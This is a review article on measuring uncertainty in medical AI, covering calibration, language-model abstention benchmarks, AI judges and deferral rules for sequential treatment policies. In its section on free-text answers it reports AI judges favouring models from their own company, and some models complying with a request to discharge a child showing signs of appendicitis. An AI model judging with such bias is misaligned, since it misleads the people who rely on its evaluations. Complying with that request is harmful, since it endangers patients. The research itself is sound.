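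They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step, using entropy to measure uncertainty, and recalculated the AUROC for the conditions each time. The AUROC averaged 0.705 over all the steps, which is worse than with no deferral. The average calibration error looked excellent at 2.08 percentage points, but it was 49.20 points among patients who had the condition and 8.86 among those who did not. In MedFuse and two other models that combine records and X-rays, conditions with a larger calibration error among patients who had them also had worse results after deferral.

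Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the models are badly overconfident about ill patients and that this makes selective prediction fail. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. Model B tells 60 of the 100 ill patients "no" with 70% confidence and the other 40 "no" with 95% confidence. All of these answers are wrong, so its calibration error among ill patients is

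0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80

or 80 points, although every risk it gives is correct. Nobody knows in advance who is ill, so only a nearly perfect model could have a small error in that group. The fall in AUROC can have the same cause. If a clinic removes the 200 uncertain patients, model B gives everyone left the same 5% risk. Its AUROC for the disease drops from 0.72 to 0.50 while its error rate halves.

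The study still gives strong reason not to rely on average calibration error. The average of 2.08 points doesn't show how confidently the model misses rare conditions. The remedies had mixed results. Temperature scaling left the AUROC after deferral at 0.705, as expected for a method that barely changes the ranking. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, but the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error rose to 4.88 points.

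### Stated confidence in language models

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
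| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The specialty mattered more than the model. The average error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

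The largest of these differences are probably real, but the small ones are not worth interpreting. Each figure is an average over sets of 100 questions, so chance could account for most of the 0.041. Boie and colleagues also note that they did not control for question difficulty.

The bigger limitation is that calibration error doesn't show whether the models could pick out their own mistakes. If GPT-5 had given a confidence score of 90 on every question, its calibration error would have been about 0.035, assuming its accuracy followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across specialties. That is better than any of the six models achieved, even though a constant score contains no information about individual questions.

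Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three older models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Among the 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation, the share with a confidence of 8 or more was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok 4. A rule that sent only answers below 8 to a clinician would have caught none of Grok's clinically significant errors. But these percentages don't show whether the models gave lower confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones. If, for example, 99% of Claude's correct answers had a confidence of 8 or more, a score below 8 would be a strong warning sign.

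### Differences between specialties

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) measured both calibration and ranking. It tested ten open models on 1,810 questions covering six common specialties, such as cardiology, and five that exams rarely include, such as occupational therapy. For two models that write out their reasoning, the table shows each measure's AUROC for errors, followed by its calibration error.

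| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661, 0.168 | 0.735, 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686, 0.097 | 0.773, 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.793, 0.014 | 0.769, 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 answers | 0.837, 0.051 | 0.861, 0.065 |

Semantic entropy ranked errors best and also did well with most of the other models, but it requires ten answers to every question. The "features of the reasoning" are its length, the number of self-directed questions in it, and how often the word "Wait" appears. Testoni and Calixto fitted a formula to these features on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The formula needs only one answer per question, which makes it attractive for a busy clinic. Its calibration error was low, but the comparison is unfair because they used correct answers to fit this measure and did not recalibrate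 the others.

Models that did better on one of accuracy, calibration and ranking often did worse on another. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC for errors overall but one of the worst calibration errors. In obstetrics and gynaecology it ranked its errors better than any other model, but it answered only about 51% of the questions correctly, so a clinic would still have to review about half of its answers. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated. On questions about procedures, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned for medicine, was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and ranking.

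They also tested conformal sets with a 90% coverage target on the six common specialties. Coverage was 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, 90.1% for OpenBioLLM and 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-70B. With 870 questions, a method whose true coverage is 90% would usually score between 88% and 92%, so Llama's shortfall is unlikely to be chance. OpenBioLLM met the target with larger sets than DeepSeek, averaging 1.40 answers against 1.18. The results for single specialties are less certain because each specialty had 145 questions, and chance alone would spread the scores from about 85% to 95%. OpenBioLLM's 86.2% in infectious diseases is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

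### Tests in which the model should decline

All the tests so far evaluate a numerical measure of uncertainty. Other researchers test what a model does when it can decline to answer. They usually remove either the correct option from an exam question or facts that the answer depends on.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark from two collections of medical exam questions. They tested open models, including the Qwen family, and commercial models such as GPT-4.1. Adding an option to abstain enlarged the models' conformal sets more than removing key facts did. This may be partly because the extra option is itself a possible member of the set. Letting Qwen models think before answering made them slightly less likely to abstain.

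People also judged a sample of the questions with missing facts and considered abstention appropriate for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those questions, and 71.43% of all its abstentions in the sample were appropriate. Machcha and colleagues take the last figure to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. However, the three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. If so, the model declined 5 of the 38 questions it should have declined (13%) and 2 of the 11 it could have answered (18%). Its abstentions were then no better targeted than random ones, though seven is too few to be sure.

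In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", which they described to the model as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain why models rarely abstained when the question was hidden, because no amount of knowledge would have revealed the answer.

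The wording of the abstention option has a large effect. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On difficult real cases from JAMA with the right answer removed, GPT-5.2 abstained in just over half of cases when the option read "None of the Above". The rate fell to 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". With four options, random picking would give 25%. When both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" were available, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

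Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them avoid admitting uncertainty, but they did not test this. The literal meaning of the options could also explain some of the drop. A model that has worked out the right diagnosis but can't find it in the list knows the answer, so "None of the Above" is true and "I don't know" is not. That wouldn't excuse choosing a wrong diagnosis instead. An abstention rate therefore means little unless the study also reports the exact wording of the option.

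In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) mixed answerable questions with questions whose correct option they had removed. Models could abstain by leaving the answer field empty. Half the questions came from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, and half from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option instead of abstaining. The safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident.

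| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

For every model except Grok 3, the safety prompt barely affected accuracy on the answerable questions, which fell by an average of one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but also got more of the answerable ones wrong or left them blank. A prompt like this is easy to add and worth using, but the models still chose a wrong option in 29% to 66% of cases.

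Removing the correct option tests whether a model can detect that the right answer is missing, which is narrower than the ability to defer the right patients. The closest clinical equivalent is a patient whose disease isn't on a system's fixed list of diagnoses. Clinics more often need to know whether a model is likely to be wrong about a question that does have an answer, and a model that is good at detecting missing answers could be bad at this.

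### Free-text answers and the choice of judge

Handler and colleagues also tested free-text answers to 861 health questions. The models were much more careful when danger was obvious. On urgent questions with missing details, they gave advice without appropriate escalation in 5% to 36% of cases. On questions with missing details and no obvious danger, they answered without asking for clarification in 73% to 96% of cases. The second range may overstate the risk because it counts any direct answer, including general advice that ends by recommending a doctor.

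Other failures were clearly dangerous. One request described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

Free-text replies have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether each one was cautious enough. GPT-5.4 was the judge for the main results above, and it also had the lowest failure rate on the 861 questions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it. But *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that when four models each judged replies from all four, they tended to rate models from their own company more favourably. The advantage for GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model looked safest.

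The judges also tended to be more lenient than doctors. On 50 replies to messages with the second half cut off, the judges rated 66% to 84% suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% that way, so doctors don't agree on the standard either. The cuts were also crude, since the author's own check found that 14 of the 33 different messages were still answerable. A study that relies on an AI judge should at least use one from another company and have two or more clinicians mark a sample.

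### Results for newer models

Afrasyab tested newer models than Handler and colleagues did: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two independent clinicians marked 50 replies, 28 of which answered clinical questions that lacked necessary facts, according to Afrasyab's check. One clinician found 54% of those 28 replies not cautious enough, and the other found 32%. Afrasyab also gave the models 100 MedQA questions with the correct option removed, but made abstaining easier than Handler and colleagues had. Afrasyab listed "None of the other answers is correct" as an option and told the models in the prompt that such an option might be right. Afrasyab describes this setup as close to a best case, so abstention rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

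Explicitly telling a model to abstain if no option is valid can greatly reduce its wrong choices. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested each model on mathematics questions that it had answered correctly every time, but with the right answer removed, so simple ignorance could not explain a wrong choice. When the prompt only mentioned a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of cases. With the instruction to abstain, the rate was 9.1%. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%.

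Newer models still have trouble with harder medical questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers of eleven models on every benchmark. That rate was 17% on a reading comprehension test but 54% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) includes still newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, but its questions are about Arctic science. Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct answer was present and on about 74% when it was removed, a rise of 11.1 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose by a similar 10.8 points. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, almost never abstained when the answer was present. An abstention rate on unanswerable questions is uninformative unless the study also reports the rate on answerable ones,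 because a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### New hospitals and different patients

A measure that works on the developers' data may fail at another hospital. Lechuga López and colleagues used a single dataset and left changed clinical settings for future work. Among the language model studies, the closest thing to a test on different patients is AfriMed-QA, a set of exam questions from African medical schools. The models did about as badly on it as on US questions, but it doesn't test them on actual African patients.

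Some changes damage calibration but leave the ranking intact. Suppose model B moves to a hospital where the odds of disease are twice as high in both groups. The true risks are now 9.5% and 46%, but the model still gives 5% and 30%. The second group is still the right one to review first. However, a clinic with a 9% threshold would leave the first group unreviewed, even though its chance of error is now 9.5%. Recalibrating the model on local patients would fix this.

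Other changes, such as a new scanner, can also damage the ranking. The scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data, and the model may give wrong answers with high confidence scores. Recalibration can't repair a score that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. In the German mammography simulation, however, deferral by confidence still worked at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

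Coverage can fall just because the mix of patients changes. If prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, coverage is the promised 90% at a hospital where 20% of cases are hard, but 82.5% at a referral centre where half are. To detect such problems, developers should keep all the data from at least one hospital out of training and calibration, and report every metric for it separately. A hospital that adopts the system can also check coverage itself, and needs about 385 labelled cases to estimate a coverage of 90% to within 3 percentage points.

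### Gaps between patient groups

Selective prediction can improve average accuracy while making the answers worse for some patients. Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), as the Stanford AI Lab describes. Their medical example is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain and are still waiting for treatment.

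Across five datasets, including one of chest X-rays, average accuracy rose reliably as the models answered fewer cases. Accuracy in the worst-served group often barely improved, and on a set of celebrity photographs it fell. For the chest X-rays, the gain stayed under 10 percentage points until the model answered very few cases. The researchers had selected these X-rays to strengthen the link between drains and fluid, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary data.

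This happens because a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence for a whole group of patients. The table splits the 1,000 patients from the earlier examples into 100 with untreated fluid and 900 others. The numbers are invented, but the totals are the same as for model B.

| Group | Error rate, all patients answered | Patients answered after deferral | Error rate among those answered |
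|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated fluid (100) | 60% | 40 | 75% |
| Everyone else (900) | 4.4% | 760 | 1.3% |
| All patients (1,000) | 10% | 800 | 5% |

In the first group, the model gives right answers for 40 patients, but only 10 of those answers have high confidence. It gives wrong answers for 60 patients, and 30 of those have high confidence. Deferring the low-confidence cases therefore removes three-quarters of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for many common distributions of confidence, deferral raises a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before deferral, and lowers it otherwise.

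A group can be better off overall even when the error rate among its answered cases is higher. In this example, 60 of the 100 patients with untreated fluid now see a clinician. If the clinician is always right, the errors in the group fall from 60 to 30. Errors among everyone else fall from 40 to 10, so the group still benefits less, and the 40 patients whom the model answers get very unreliable results. Studies should report three figures for each group: the share of patients deferred, the error rate among those answered, and the errors that remain after clinicians review the rest.

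Changing the uncertainty measure did not solve the problem. Softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout both gave too much confidence to wrong answers in the worst-served groups. Training the model for similar accuracy in every group before adding deferral worked better, and the groups then improved at about the same rate. But this requires developers to know which groups matter and to label them in the training data. In the chest X-ray example, someone would have had to record which patients already had a drain.

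## Choosing measures for treatment decisions made in sequence

When an AI system recommends a series of treatments for one patient, the most useful uncertainty measure compares how the patient would fare if the AI made the current decision with how they would fare if the clinician made it. Confidence in a single recommendation is a poor substitute, because a treatment that looks safe now can leave the patient with worse options later. But the comparison is hard to make from past records, and several treatment studies from 2025 and 2026 report intervals that omit the largest sources of error.

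### Why one-step measures fall short

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure, and clinicians adjust fluids and drugs many times over several days. Suppose an AI system gives too much fluid in the morning, and some of it collects in the patient's lungs. At noon the system may recommend the right treatment for the lungs, with a justified confidence of 95%. A study that scored each recommendation separately would count the noon decision as a success, even though a better decision in the morning would have made the lung treatment unnecessary.

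Errors can also take patients into conditions that the system has less training data on. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a policy has to stay accurate for the conditions patients reach after it has changed their treatment. If the policy departs from clinicians' usual decisions, few patients in the training data will have been in those conditions.

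A late deferral to a clinician may be of little use. In HIV treatment, for example, a virus that becomes resistant to one drug often resists related drugs too. A signal that appears only after the drug has failed can be accurate, but the clinician who takes over then has fewer drugs to choose from.

Past records are also less informative about treatments than about diagnoses. Researchers testing a diagnostic model can usually find out the right diagnosis, whatever the model predicted. For treatments, records show only what happened after the treatment the clinician chose, so researchers can't count a system's errors on stored cases. Clinicians tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. Many treatments are also too rare to assess. ICU-Sepsis, a test environment built from intensive care records, has 713 patient conditions and 25 treatments.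 *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that there are enough records to estimate the effects of only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, or 13%.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents a method for this problem called Sequential Learning-to-Defer. The method takes a fixed AI policy, which a hospital may be unable to change for regulatory reasons, and determines when a clinician should take over. It needs records from the hospital that will use the policy, including the treatments its clinicians chose.

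The method first estimates how patients respond to each treatment, and how uncertain those estimates are. Suppose seven of ten patients in the same condition improved on a drug. If the method starts from a prior equivalent to having seen one patient improve and one not, the estimated chance of improvement is 8/12, or 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If 70 of 100 patients had improved, the standard deviation would be about 5 points. The resulting distribution over possible response rates is called the posterior. Joshi and colleagues draw 200 complete models of patient behaviour from it. The models vary widely where records are scarce, but little elsewhere. The method makes separate estimates for each time step because a treatment's effect can change, for example as a virus mutates.

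In each sampled model, the method calculates two values. A value is the total reward the patient can expect from now on, where the reward is a score that researchers assign to good and bad outcomes. One value assumes that the AI makes the current decision, and the other assumes that the clinician does. For all later steps, both assume that whoever the deferral rule selects will make the decision. The comparison is therefore between deferring now and waiting at least one more step. The system defers if

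share of sampled models in which (value if AI acts now) < (value if clinician acts now − c) is greater than τ

The cost c is the penalty for deferring, in the same units as the value. It works like the review cost in the extended version of Chow's rule. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic care, so that the system defers more readily. The threshold τ is the largest acceptable probability that acting now is worse than deferring.

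The method has to know the later deferral decisions before it can calculate the earlier values, so it works backwards from the last step. Suppose a patient has two decisions left. By the second, the patient will either still be responding to treatment or have become resistant. For a responding patient the AI's value is 90 and the clinician's is 88, so the AI should act. For a resistant patient the values are 20 and 40, so the clinician should. At the first decision, the AI's choice leads to resistance in 30% of patients and the clinician's in 10%. Leaving out the cost of deferral, the values at the first decision are

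AI acts now: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75

Clinician acts now: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85

Deferring now is 10 points better, even though the patient is still responding well. If the method assumed that the AI would make every later decision, the 40s would be 20s and the advantage would be 14 points. That would overstate the need to defer now, because the clinician can step in later.

### When the majority of models and the average disagree

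The example above used one model. The table uses invented values of the current decision in five sampled models to show a real problem with the rule.

| Sampled model | AI acts now | Clinician acts now, net of cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 66 | +24 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
| 3 | 58 | 64 | −6 |
| 4 | 85 | 67 | +18 |
| 5 | 55 | 63 | −8 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | +5 |

The AI is worse in three of the five models (60%). This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system defers even though the AI's average value is higher.

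If the five models are equally plausible and the values include everything that matters, deferring to the clinician is a mistake that loses 5 points on average. The rule counts the models in which the clinician does better but ignores the size of the differences. The probability of an error is enough for a single diagnosis where all errors are equally serious, but here the AI does worse than the clinician by 3, 6 and 8 points in three models and better by 24 and 18 points in the other two.

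The same flaw can also make the rule too permissive. Suppose the AI's values were 67, 66, 65, 68 and 10. The AI would be slightly better than the clinician in four models and far worse in the fifth, with an average of 55 against the clinician's 65. Because the AI would be worse in only 20% of the models, the system would let it act at a threshold of 0.5. The system would let it act even at 0.2, because it stops the AI only when the share exceeds the threshold.

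There are still reasons to defer in the original example. The values of 90 and 85 may be too high, since an algorithm that searches for the best treatment tends to pick those whose benefits the data exaggerate. If both values were really 70, the AI's average would be 63, and deferring would be right. A clinic may also care more about avoiding bad results than achieving very good ones, and the AI's lowest value is 55 while the clinician's is 63. But it's better to build that preference into the values, or set an explicit limit on the acceptable loss, than to rely on a count of models.

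A study that uses this method should therefore report the average difference, the share of models in which the AI is worse, and the average loss in those models (5.7 points here). A sensible rule would be to defer when the average difference is negative or when the worst losses exceed a limit that clinicians set beforehand. Collecting more data may also be worthwhile. If the clinic knew which of the five models was right, it could choose the better option for that model and average 73.4 points, 3.4 more than always letting the AI act.

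### How well the method performed

Joshi and colleagues tested the method in four settings. The first was an artificial problem in which the AI makes harmful choices some steps before the patient reaches a bad state. The second was a simulator of ten adolescents with type 1 diabetes whose response to insulin drifts over 24 hours. The other two used records from 32,960 people with HIV. The table shows the average total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

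| Who decides | Artificial | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Clinician policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Full method, 200 models | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| Same, one model | 8.0 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| Same, immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
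| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |

The full method had the highest reward in every column, though its lead over the clinician policy in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. Looking ahead clearly helped in the artificial problem. When deferral carried no penalty, the version that considered only the immediate reward did not defer until the patient was already in the bad state.

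The evidence that measuring uncertainty helped is weaker. Using one sampled model instead of 200 ignores uncertainty about how patients respond. This made almost no difference in the artificial problem or in diabetes, where the single-model version got nearly the same reward with fewer deferrals. It made a large difference only for HIV, where nobody knows the true values and Joshi and colleagues had to calculate the rewards with a model estimated from patient records. They also reported each method at its best-performing settings, which may overstate how well all of them perform. For the full method, the best thresholds were between 0.2 and 0.4, so it could defer even when the AI's choice was better in most of the sampled models.

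The clinicians were also simulated, by another algorithm for diabetes and by treatment plans for the HIV cases. Those plans were based on guidelines or supplied by clinical collaborators. The method assumes that a clinician who takes over will follow the expected policy exactly, and that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

Mozannar and Sontag designed their method for single decisions, so its poor results here aren't surprising. But learned deferral can also underperform on single decisions. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared two such methods with ordinary uncertainty measures on eye data and found that some of the measures were generally better for choosing which cases to defer and more robust to unfamiliar data.

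### Disagreement between value estimates

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use a signal that is much easier to compute. Five neural networks each estimate the value of every treatment. For each treatment, the system calculates the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the five estimates divided by the absolute value of their average. It consults an expert if the largest coefficient exceeds about 0.2.

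This kind of disagreement can reveal a lack of data. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021), epistemic uncertainty about sepsis treatment was high only for patient conditions that were rare in the records. But the coefficient of variation is a bad measure of disagreement because it depends on where the value scale has its zero. In the five-model example, the AI's values average 70 with a standard deviation of 16.3, so the coefficient is 0.23 and the system would consult an expert. Adding 30 points to every value would lower the coefficient to 0.16, and the system would no longer consult an expert, even though the better option in each model would be the same.

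Another problem with taking the largest coefficient across all treatments is that disagreement about a drug the system would never recommend can trigger a consultation. It would be better to have each network calculate the difference between the recommended treatment and the best alternative, and then check whether the networks agree on which is better.

In tests on simulated patients, the system referred 13.1% of steps to an expert, compared with 13.7% to 20.8% for four other algorithms. Qin and colleagues present this as reducing workload without reducing safety. However, every algorithm passed the rule-based safety check, and they don't report whether the system's recommendations were worse at the steps it referred than at the others. That comparison matters because referring 13.1% of steps at random would produce the same workload.

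In the follow-up paper *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026), Qin, Sood and colleagues applied the same score to records of 587 people with ovarian cancer. The system referred 39.9% of cases for help, which came from a trained outcome model instead of a clinician. Qin, Sood and colleagues attribute the higher rate to genuine clinical uncertainty, but scarce data could also explain it. The two most common regimens made up 59% of the 2,552 treatment events, leaving an average of about 23 for each of the other 45 combinations.

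Other researchers use uncertainty to compare treatments directly. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) estimates treatment values from many resampled datasets and uses a statistical test to decide which alternatives are worse than the recommended treatment. But the researchers choose the number of resamples, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes policies that recommend several treatments when the data don't distinguish between them. This suits clinicians who have to consider cost, side effects and the patient's preferences anyway.

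### Cautious lower bounds

A cautious system judges each option by a low estimate of its value instead of the average. Subtracting one standard deviation in the five-model example gives 53.7 for the AI and 63.4 for the clinician, so the system would defer to the clinician. With a penalty below about a third of a standard deviation, it would choose the AI instead. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), the recommended sepsis treatment also changed with the weights given to model uncertainty and to clinicians' usual choices. A study should therefore report which recommendations change across a reasonable range of penalties.

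Many systems instead use caution in training. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, uses pessimistic value estimates and excludes treatments that clinicians were unlikely to choose. This guards against overestimating the benefits of rare treatments, but it also keeps the system from recommending a good treatment that clinicians seldom use. Zhao warns that such caution is evidence about an algorithm's statistical behaviour and does not certify clinical safety. If a harmful treatment looks good in the records because healthier patients received it, penalizing treatments with few records won't correct the error.

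### The full distribution of returns

Some systems estimate the whole range of returns, or total rewards, that a patient might get. Suppose one treatment always leads to a return of 70, and another leads to 85 for 80% of patients and 10 for the rest. Both average 70, but many patients would prefer the safer one. A system that learned only average values would rate the two equally.

This distribution mostly describes aleatoric uncertainty, so it doesn't replace the comparison across sampled models. A system can learn a narrow distribution from a few similar patients and be wrong about the next one. Rare disastrous outcomes are the hardest part of the distribution to estimate, and they usually matter most.

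*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* applies this approach to insulin doses in intensive care. The study reports bootstrap confidence intervals for the policy's average value, which describe performance uncertainty. A study of this kind should also report the spread of results between patients.

### Confidence intervals for a policy's value

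Before using a policy, a hospital needs to know whether it would improve results on average. Researchers usually estimate this from records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment, an approach called off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy.

The number of patients whose treatment matches the policy at every decision falls quickly as decisions add up. Suppose that at each of ten decisions, the policy picks a treatment that clinicians choose half the time. One patient in 1,024 will match it at all ten, so a dataset of 10,000 patients contains about ten useful ones. Studies should report this number, the effective sample size, next to the interval.

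*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used importance sampling to evaluate a policy for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The policy would have given the drug to 87% of patients in the external datasets, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. Its estimated value was 31 points higher than that of clinicians' decisions, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 validation patients from the hospitals where the researchers developed the policy, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

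These intervals account for chance in which patients were in the data, but not for hidden differences between patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues separately tested how much such differences could matter. Treatment that matched the policy was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). They calculated that a hidden factor could explain this away if its presence raised the chance of matching the policy by about 46% and its absence raised the risk of death by as much. By the same formula, about 27% for each would be enough to make the interval include no effect. The data did not record the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, both of which could matter. The results also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour time steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

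*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes accounting for hidden factors in the deferral rule. The user sets a limit on how strongly such factors could have influenced clinicians' choices, and the system withholds a recommendation if the combined uncertainty is too large. Researchers can't determine the right limit from the data, so they should report results for several limits.

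Researchers often group irregular records into fixed periods, which can also bias the estimate by making an insulin dose appear to come before the glucose reading that prompted it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in over 70% of the pairs that fell within the same period. They then trained policies on records from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and tested them in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour periods did worse than the simulated clinician, but evaluation on grouped records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A bootstrap interval around such an estimate would be centred on the wrong value.

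Narrow intervals are therefore weak evidence on their own. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* reports a value of 1.94 (1.91 to 1.96) for the policy and 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for the clinicians in one dataset. The intervals don't overlap, but a modest bias could account for the 0.10 gap.

Agreement between several estimation methods is no substitute for an interval. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* treats close agreement between four methods as a sign of stability. All four used the same records, so a factor missing from them could bias all four estimates. *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning*, a sports study, also gives no intervals, but it is more careful because it states that agreement between its three methods doesn't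 measure uncertainty.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024) systematically reviewed 36 articles from a search up to March 2022. All 36 reported that the algorithm outperformed clinicians, but only on past data, and none showed better outcomes for patients. Publication bias may explain part of this, but an evaluation that nearly every published policy passes does little to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

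### Bounds for treatments that clinicians rarely gave

When the records contain too few examples of a treatment, researchers can calculate the best and worst values a policy could have. Alif and colleagues did this for ICU-Sepsis, where the value is the probability of survival. For the lower bound, they assumed that every rarely given treatment leads to death. For the upper bound, they assumed that these treatments work as well as the common ones do on average for the same condition. The upper bound is valid only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit, so they also calculated one without that assumption.

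| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, common treatments only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same method, any treatment | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Clinicians | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Random treatment | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ICU-Sepsis normally uses the average of the common treatments, which makes random treatment look about as good as clinicians' decisions. The bounds show that this result comes from an assumption rather than the records.

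One policy is certainly better than another, given the recorded treatment effects, if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Among pairs where at least one policy used rare treatments, this test settled 6.6% of comparisons without further assumptions. Assuming that rare treatments had no hidden benefit raised the figure to 46.3%, but half of the extra conclusions failed if those treatments had 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

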